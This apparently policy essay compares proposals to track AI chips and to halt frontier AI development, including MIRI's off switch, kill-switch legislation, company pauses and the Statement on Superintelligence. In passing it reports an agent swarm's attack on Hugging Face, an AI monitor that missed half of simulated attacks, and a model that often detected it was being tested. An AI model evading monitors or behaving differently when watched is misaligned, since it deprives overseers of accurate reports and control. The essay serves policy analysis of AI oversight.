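The largest addition to the list of tracked chips would be those in American data centres. Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as covering chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's requirement applies to non-US neoclouds. Neither would track the chips OpenAI or Anthropic has in the US, although American companies train many of the most advanced models. A moderate who supports tracking to stay ahead of China has no obvious reason to want these chips tracked, and the companies would probably resist it. Pessimists and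 moderates are therefore most likely to disagree about tracking chips in the US.

A complete register also matters more for a halt. Ten thousand H100s working at full speed could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law, in about four months. In practice a training run would be slower, but that many missing chips would still be a serious gap. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s (an invented figure) and owners declared the 99% that Kokotajlo thinks sits in large data centres, the remaining 1% would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which could do the same work in about 12 days. The gap is less dangerous than this arithmetic suggests, because somebody would first have to gather and connect the scattered chips unnoticed. But chips that Chinese companies made themselves might never enter an American register.

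Owners would need a deadline for declaring chips they bought before the register existed, with inspections afterwards. Officials would also need to tell whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers. Fleet Intelligence already records how hard the chips are working, but both uses can keep them busy. A register also can't stop a chip from running. Fleet Intelligence is read-only, and remote disabling would need hardware or software that Nvidia says it doesn't have.

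### Objections to tracking

A foreign cloud company may not want to send an American supplier a continuous record of how busy its machines are, because the American government can require the supplier to hand over its records. Nvidia replies that its monitoring program only reads data and that anyone can inspect the source code. Customers can see what the program collects, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data. A better reply is that location verification doesn't need most of this information. A chip's signed answer identifies it, and the delay before the answer arrives shows roughly where it is, without revealing anything about the customer's work. A law could require this timing test and leave the health monitoring optional. Enforcing a halt would require more intrusive monitoring, and people who fear surveillance could reasonably worry that location verification would make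 it easier to introduce.

Tracking could create security holes, because any program that sends messages out of a data centre gives attackers another program to search for flaws. The register would also be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries, because it would show where the world's AI chips are. According to TRT World, security specialists say location verification needn't compromise the chip or its owner's secrets. A function that only signs a number is simpler to examine than full monitoring software, and independent experts could test it before the Commerce Department required it. The register would be harder to protect, because any central list would be useful to a spy who stole it.

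Reber's point about secret backdoors is weaker here because customers would know about the tracking. But Beijing's suspicion may not depend much on secrecy. A Chinese official could reasonably distrust any American function in a chip that China depends on, even one that anyone can inspect.

**Buyers may turn to Chinese chips.** Nvidia argues that export controls help Huawei, and tracking could too, since buyers outside China might choose Huawei to avoid it. Few large customers could switch soon, because Huawei makes too few chips. Some buyers would also accept tracking in return for quicker approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". The objection will become stronger as Huawei grows.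 Pessimists would worry less about the lost sales than about the untracked chips, which would leave a gap in any future halt.

Most of the cost of tracking chips would be staff time, since Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free and timing tests need only a limited number of servers in trusted places. Rudometkin said honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks, now faced an entirely new layer of compliance. He supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Reliable tracking might eventually reduce the compliance burden if officials let customers with a good record skip some of the paperwork checks. Officials would have to spend some of the savings on inspectors, because someone has to go and look for every chip that doesn't respond in time.

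## Preparing the means to halt AI development

Halting frontier AI development in every country would take legal powers, inspectors and perhaps a new kind of chip, as well as a register showing officials where AI chips are. No government could assemble all of that in a few weeks, so MIRI wants governments to prepare now, before anyone has decided on a halt. It thinks people who oppose a halt have good reasons to support the preparation.

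### Three kinds of switch

People use "kill switch" to mean shutting down a single misbehaving AI system, pausing one company's training, or being able to stop frontier development across countries. MIRI means the third, which it calls an "off switch".

Shutting down one system can be easy if the company controls the servers. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that locally "you literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

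Noticing the problem in time is harder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI overhauled its response system. An AI monitor now reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). But when Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past an AI monitor ten times each, the monitor missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

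The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, far more than any penalty in California's SB 53.

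Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also applies only to systems offered to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would probably not have covered the attack.

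The bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that a supermajority in Congress might support kill switches. Supporters might need that supermajority to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

None of this would let anybody stop AI development elsewhere. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The obvious objection to a switch in one country, which the title expresses, is that American companies would build superintelligence anyway.

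### MIRI's four scenarios

In their 2025 research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher define the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. They keep it separate from the halt itself, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers had good grounds for thinking they could continue without catastrophe. They compare this path with three others and rate how much of each major risk it involves:

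| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races for control over global AI development | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
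| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back because rivals threaten to wreck their AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher think a national project would have to succeed at too many things. The United States would need to stay ahead, avoid a war with its rivals, keep the technology from terrorists, build aligned AI, and prevent anyone from using that AI to seize power. They expect Light-Touch, which resembles the present, to end with companies openly releasing very capable models. They doubt that better defences could keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. If countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, each country's security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments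 to see inside and cause damage. Few levels of security would meet both conditions, and there could be none if training stopped needing thousands of chips in one place.

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The table also seems to favour the halt over the other scenarios. It lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback but still rates the risks of war and loss of control as low, although a halt that one major country secretly broke could carry a high risk of both. They do admit that the halt, their preferred scenario, is "not a complete strategy", because somebody would still have to work out how to resume development safely.

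Moderates would dispute the risk of losing control given in the row on the national project. Barnett and Scher say they took that scenario partly from Amodei's writing. It resembles his idea of using an American lead to gain time for safety, although he also wants laws and international coordination. If careful developers can probably align superintelligence, that risk falls to medium or low, and the halt loses much of its advantage. The ranking will therefore persuade only people who already share MIRI's view of alignment.

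### What an off switch would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a shorter paper from the same group, divides the technical part of the switch into 35 measures and grades how ready the technology is for each. Fifteen receive a high grade, meaning they face no technological hurdle, and 12 receive a medium grade, meaning they need significant work. The other eight have no working prototype.

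| Group of measures | What it would restrict | Ready in 2025 | Not ready in 2025 | In place by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Hidden stocks of chips, which nobody can inspect or shut down | Shipment records, inspections, constant monitoring of data centres | Chips that prove their own location, moving chips into a few declared data centres | Nvidia's tracking of some foreign chips |
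| Chip manufacturing | The supply of new chips | Spotting new factories, closing factories in a way others can verify | Checking that new chips contain the required controls | Export controls on chipmaking machines |
| Use of chips | Large training runs and, if necessary, the running of dangerous models | Compute thresholds, controls at the data centre | Monitoring built into chips or software, limits on home computers | Compute thresholds that trigger disclosure but limit nothing |
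| Other monitoring | Dangerous projects that a count of chips would miss | Capability reports, outside evaluations, whistleblower channels, espionage | AI systems that act as auditors | Some state and EU reporting rules, voluntary evaluators inside companies |
| Spread of models | Use of dangerous models that already exist | Access for selected users only, limits on open release | Models that work only on certain hardware or can't be retrained | Mostly company policies |
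| Research | Discoveries that make training cheaper | Tracking key researchers, instructing models not to help with AI research | Defining and policing forbidden research | Anthropic's short waiting period |

The readiness grades do not measure political feasibility. Governments could send inspectors to data centres today, but no treaty lets them do so abroad. The grades are also more than a year old, and the low grade for chips that prove their location looks out of date now that Nvidia has demonstrated location estimates.

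The measures needed to halt AI development depend on when governments act. Before anybody has trained a dangerous model, limiting large training runs might be enough. Afterwards, authorities would have to control inference and post-training, the further training that companies use to improve a trained model, which would affect many more people. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt ordinary home computers, but they say this might not be possible if dangerous models have already spread or have become cheap to train.

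They apply the list to five plans for restricting AI, two of them their own. Their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan assumes that governments do little until AI has caused serious harm. Governments would then set up worldwide monitoring of chips as an emergency response, and either shut all the chips off or allow uses that inspectors can verify. The other plan, a moratorium on making new AI chips, avoids the hardest part of verification because inspectors wouldn't need to know what any chip was computing, only that a few dozen very large and fragile factories had stopped making AI chips.

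A moratorium on AI development gets weaker with every month of delay. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, there would be about 78% more computing power if the moratorium started six months late.

### Putting the limit into the chip

Some researchers would rather build the restriction into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working if their licence expired. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described a stricter version to Hall, in which every data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities each minute to keep running.

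A licence like this could stop chips within minutes and restart them just as fast. But chips that companies already own would keep running without it, and CNAS says today's versions need hardening against sophisticated workarounds. The countries that make or use advanced chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism. An attacker who blocked the messages could shut down every service that depended on those chips.

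Under a newer proposal, the "hardwired pause", factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, some with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Companies would gradually retire the older chips. People could still use AI, but training would stop for perhaps ten years. More than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada published the proposal in October 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

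Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by some of the report's authors, argues that the chip supply chain makes a pause feasible. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines depend on mirrors from a single German firm. Chips built for one AI model sell poorly today because a better model soon replaces it, a problem the article argues a pause would remove. The article would also allow "scientific preserves" under international control, with some chips capable of training models.

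A licence is better in an emergency because it acts at once, but it depends entirely on who issues it. The hardwired pause would do nothing about a rogue system next week, and governments would still have to watch all the old chips for its first few years. Once those chips were gone, no official would need to hold a key, and a country that wanted to cheat would have to start making the forbidden chips again. The pause would also be slow to undo, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the halt might be a mistake.

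### Backing the switch without backing its use

Barnett and Scher write that there may be no consensus on a halt, but it "should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development". They add that the same tools would be useful to people who aren't worried about alignment, for example against terrorism.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made the same case to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he conceded that "branding is hard" and explained that an off switch means the capability to impose strict limits on the most powerful general systems if the political will emerges, and needn't shut down all AI development. He said that political will doesn't exist yet.

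In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*). The company mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down". Reece noted that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in.

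Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that developing advanced AI safely requires three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how much risk a new capability brings, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety demands it. Someone who accepts this list needs a working means of halting development, even if they expect to use it rarely.

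MIRI's list of requirements includes reports on capabilities, outside evaluations, auditors inside companies, whistleblower channels, restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and records of chip shipments. Amodei has backed most of these for his own reasons. In his November essay, he asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills.

Moderates would find other items much harder to accept. Under "research", Barnett and colleagues list tracking where leading researchers are and who they work for, and monitoring their computers. Surveillance of scientists restricts people from the first day, whereas a kill switch in a data centre has no effect until someone uses it. So the claim that readiness and use are separate questions holds for only some of MIRI's list. I don't see how anyone could build the research controls without first deciding on something close to a halt.

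### What moderates backed in 2026

The AI company employees who called for a slowdown titled their letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei adopted the phrase in September, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

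METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period to control this acceleration. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

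Research continues during a waiting period because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the previous model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. During a 90-day wait, research runs at two-thirds of the speed possible with the new model, so the company loses 30 days of progress. If the new model would raise the speed only from 2 to 2.2 times, the company loses about 8 days. The wait delays research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei most wants a delay.

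The 14-day wait left the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a pessimist, almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that it takes six generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Even then, six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days.

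The same calculation for the legal version gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That looks much better, since Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. But if each wait delays progress by only a third of its length, as in the invented example, the gain shrinks to four to six months.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that slowing from 90 km/h to 85 doesn't help and the driver has to stop.

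OpenAI published its proposal on the same day, 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if nobody could understand it. Before crossing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) writes that Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it should get.

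OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute within one company, but a model tested on easy text will score better than an equally good one tested on difficult text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check, and its post doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

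Both companies also paused or delayed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says it lost ground to rivals as a result. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It says it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, notes that both companies still kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, before it paused general releases.

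These pauses show that a frontier company can survive stopping for weeks, but also why it is unlikely to stop for long. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week of delay lets a rival win customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first. OpenAI had also paused its largest training run before releasing its Astra model. Its outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and OpenAI released the model even though they said they couldn't judge whether it was safe.

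| | What would stop | Who would have to comply | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A dangerous system already on offer | Large operators in the United States | Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's training delay | Main training of one model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic | Nobody with legal powers |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve future ones | Anthropic | Nobody with legal powers |
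| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | The same | American frontier companies | A qualified agency |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Models above a threshold without good enough safeguards | Leading developers, if they agree | Not specified |
| MIRI's off switch | All dangerous frontier development | Every country | Governments, through inspection and monitoring of chips |

The legal wait is close to one of the research measures on MIRI's list, an instruction to AI models not to help with AI research, except that the wait expires. OpenAI's thresholds resemble another item on the list, capability levels that trigger a required response. No measure that moderates have backed includes the means to stop every developer at once. A different principle in Amodei's plan comes closest, since it would let the government block an unsafe training run. An agency with that power over each American company could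 in practice stop them all, but it could not stop a company in China.

Zvi thinks Amodei should say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. A reliable way to halt AI development would address only the first of these reasons. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

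### Objections and replies

Governments could abuse the power to turn off the world's AI chips by using it against a critic or a rival country. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have this power. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones.

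Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after companies have released it would take far more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all. This is a good argument for controls on chip factories, which affect a few companies, but a poor one for monitoring researchers, which is itself very intrusive. Several countries could share the authority to license chips, so that none could switch them off alone, but they would then need an agreement to act in an emergency.

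An off switch for AI might go unused. Vermeer says companies have little incentive to use even a switch that is trivial to build, since they would lose money and customers by shutting down. Governments face a similar problem on a larger scale, and Nitzberg points out that officials might have to decide before they have all the facts. The existence of a switch can also make people complacent. Trump has said of rogue AI that "we always have something to stop them", although no such device exists.

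The best reply to this objection is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for a single agent, because staff have to justify letting it continue. Expiring chip licences would do the same for a whole industry, since officials would have to keep renewing them. Governments could also agree in advance on which test results or accidents would trigger a halt. Without some such arrangement, I think the objection is right, and pessimists should not count an off switch as protection.

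Someone would cheat during a halt. The hardwired pause proposal concedes that nobody could detect a person training a small model on one computer, but argues that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, all disguised as something else. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could pass California's threshold within two weeks but would need a year at full speed to perform 30 times as many operations. A halt can therefore tolerate some missing chips if it only has to prevent much larger training runs, but not if it has to prevent every new model near the current frontier. Spies and whistleblowers would help expose cheating under either kind of halt, because a project of that size needs many people to keep quiet.

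**Training keeps getting cheaper.** This is the most difficult objection for any plan that relies on counting chips. Imagine a training run that needs 300,000 chips today. If researchers halved the requirement every year, the same run would need about 300 chips after ten years. If they cut it to a third every year, it would need five, and no inspector could find those. (These rates are illustrative.)

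According to the hardwired pause proposal, the pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A halt would probably slow those gains, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Barnett and colleagues would also ban the research itself, which raises the problem of surveillance again. A halt based only on chips delays AI development, but a pessimist who thinks alignment will take decades needs the more intrusive research ban.

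The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed arms control negotiators, don't expect a treaty, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect an "AI Chernobyl", an accident that kills many people, to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal instead. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify Chinese compliance with such a deal doesn't exist yet.

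Even someone who doubts that China would agree to a deal today has a strong reason to prepare, because leaders who suddenly wanted a deal but had no way to check it might sign something worthless or nothing at all. The same argument favours the verification methods that need the least trust. A foreign government can watch chip factories by satellite and monitor their electricity use, but it would need access to the data centre to check what a chip is computing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys both one-sided and joint methods of verification for this reason.

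Zvi thinks the United States has a bigger lead over China than Amodei says, and could therefore slow down for longer while it negotiated. But a lead of months would be too short for the decades-long halt MIRI wants, which would require China to join and the United States to open its own data centres to Chinese inspectors. No moderate offers such inspections in the 2026 proposals described here.

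## Calls to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI wants governments to build the means to stop AI development and decide later whether to use them. Other campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence now. In October 2025 they began collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to enact one in the United States. People with very different fears signed the statement, but the bill has much narrower support.

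### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that supported the survey of national security practitioners, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

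The signing page for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, and signatories don't have to choose among them. It also includes praise for innovative AI tools, so people who like most AI can sign.

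The sentence does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public has to approve, or who would decide that both conditions have been met. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in five years and someone who expects it to take fifty can therefore both sign.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a version of FLI's launch announcement, lists the best-known signatories. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and five Nobel laureates. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. So did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

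At launch, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories, while The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. By late July 2026 it had reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Many signatories are members of the public, so the total mostly shows how far the campaign has spread. The names on the launch list are better evidence of agreement among people who disagree about other things.

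### The two letters of 2023

FLI had also organised an open letter in March 2023 calling on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, says that he personally offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the American frontier companies and that none of them signed. His account, in Tegmark (2025), *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, doesn't give their reasons.

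| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
| What it asks for | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | A prohibition until both conditions hold |
| Who would have to stop something | Laboratories training larger models | Nobody | Anyone developing superintelligence |
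| Heads of frontier companies who signed | Elon Musk, who announced xAI that July | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | No American ones, according to Tegmark |

A company could sign the extinction statement and continue training models. The pause letter specifically asked laboratories to pause, but none of the leading ones did so because of it. Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

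The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets no date and names no model, so an ordinary technology company could sign it without changing anything. But several frontier companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, and their heads would have had to reject that goal to sign.

### Why moderates and pessimists signed

Some prominent signatories, including Hinton, give risk estimates closer to Amodei's than to Yudkowsky's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023.

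When Bengio explained why he signed, he assumed that people might one day build superintelligence. He said that to "safely advance" towards it, researchers must first work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, and the public needs a stronger say. Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction, and denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". A moderate who wanted strict licensing could agree with Russell's description.

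Other signatories don't want superintelligence at all. The actor Stephen Fry said it would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never reach a consensus that it is controllable. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it completely unnecessary, and Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called it immoral and dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained mainly about what AI companies already do, such as grooming children and filling screens with "slop".

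Campaigners for a halt signed too, and a commenter on Tegmark's post mentions Holly Elmore of the group PauseAI. Other commenters debated whether it matters that some supporters want "never" and others want "not until it's safe". One argued that the two groups would recommend the same thing for as long as anyone can usefully plan. Another replied that people who hope for a safe superintelligence someday wouldn't endorse actions that permanently ruled it out. The statement avoids this dispute because it only concerns the present, but legislators would have to choose between a permanent ban and a temporary one.

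### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the AI safety community has split into two camps. As he describes them, people in Camp A say that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B say that nobody should race to build it, because it could be uncontrollable, enable tyranny or cause extinction. Both camps signed the extinction statement, which hid this disagreement, but Tegmark writes that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups".

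Refusing to sign doesn't always show which camp someone belongs to. Tegmark says an employee of a top company told him he would sign but feared for his career. Tegmark therefore invited employees to sign on condition that a chosen number of their colleagues also signed. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that he disagreed with the statement but encouraged any colleague who agreed with it to sign. He expected no harm to them, because as far as he knew nobody had faced pushback for signing a petition supporting SB 1047. Another commenter didn't expect this assurance to bring in more signatures, guessing that people also worried about how the mood might change.

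Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to prefer self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. This was more accurate in 2025 than it is now. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would let the government test models and block unsafe ones, which is closer to medicine approval than to self-regulation, though he still rejects a halt. The camps now disagree mainly about whether companies should keep building more capable models while governments write the rules.

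Several commenters disliked the division into two camps. One worried that naming the camps would harden them. Another suggested a third group, of people who are unsure whether aligning superintelligence or stopping the race will be harder, and who want both efforts to have enough resources. A critic replied that almost nobody works that way in practice, but at least one commenter claimed to. He had wanted to build superintelligence before "someone evil" did, until he realised how hard alignment was. He now joins the campaign to stop the racing companies as far as it has any chance, and still thinks about how to align the systems they will build in case it fails.

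Some pessimists welcome the split. One commenter praised the statement for breaking up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who don't (Camp A). He thinks the two groups have very different aims and that it is necessary to tell Camp A its plan would kill everyone.

### What the refusers object to

The OpenAI employee found the statement "vague" and "hard to operationalize". He wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on superintelligence as opposed to AI in general. He expected that turning the statement into law would produce bad results.

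Tegmark replies that lawyers can settle the definitions later, just as countries agreed that they needed some ban on child pornography before legislators defined either "child" or "pornography". The comparison is a fair defence of a one-sentence statement, but it is less useful for writing a law. A photographer could easily avoid the banned activity, whereas companies reach more capable AI by continuing the same work that produced their current products. The analogy also shows that signing the statement commits people to little, since they can agree that something should be illegal and still vote against a particular bill.

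Another supporter answered that the statement doesn't mention laws. He pointed to the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the guidelines against contaminating other planets during space missions, both of which rested on strong consensus rather than legislation. He conceded that consensus might not be enough for AI. The 1975 precedent is weak because investors weren't offering those researchers tens of billions of dollars to continue.

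The same OpenAI employee also thinks that transparency will be essential for AI to go well, and that a prohibition would probably lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret. This objection is serious because some people support both disclosure and a ban, and a badly enforced ban could end the disclosure they already have. But it applies less to a ban with good verification, and companies already use unreleased models for months without telling the public much about them. How well a ban could be verified depends mostly on finding the chips.

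One critic of the public-approval condition had signed the extinction statement and would "happily" have signed the 2025 one if it had stopped after the scientific condition. Decades of living in California had made him sceptical of direct democracy, and he also cited Brexit. He listed things that turned out well but that he believed the public had opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seatbelt laws and unleaded petrol.

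A supporter replied that "public buy-in" needn't mean a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a collective say. The critic accepted this but thought a vote was the most likely way to find out whether the public agreed. A government that had been wrong about seatbelts, one of his examples, could have repealed the law, but people might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to want consent in advance, even for someone who distrusts polls.

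Another commenter, who leaned towards Camp A, thought that campaigners for a ban had never explained how it would work between governments. He would have taken them more seriously if they had proposed something modelled on the New START treaty or the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. He also doubted that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, because researchers can learn from models that fall just short of it.

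### What the polls can show

FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. As Hardin summarises it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The announcement paraphrases the questions and doesn't give the sample size.

Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100%. If so, his 95% includes people who want ordinary safety rules and probably some who had no opinion. The 64% is the relevant figure for the statement, and it concerns only the scientific condition. The question as paraphrased also mentions no downside to waiting. Some people who want to wait for proof of safety might answer differently if told that China might not wait.

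In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". This matches FLI's figure only by coincidence, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who answers "too fast" might want a ban, a waiting period or just fewer data centres. In another recent AP-NORC poll, run with an energy institute at the University of Chicago, 53% said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

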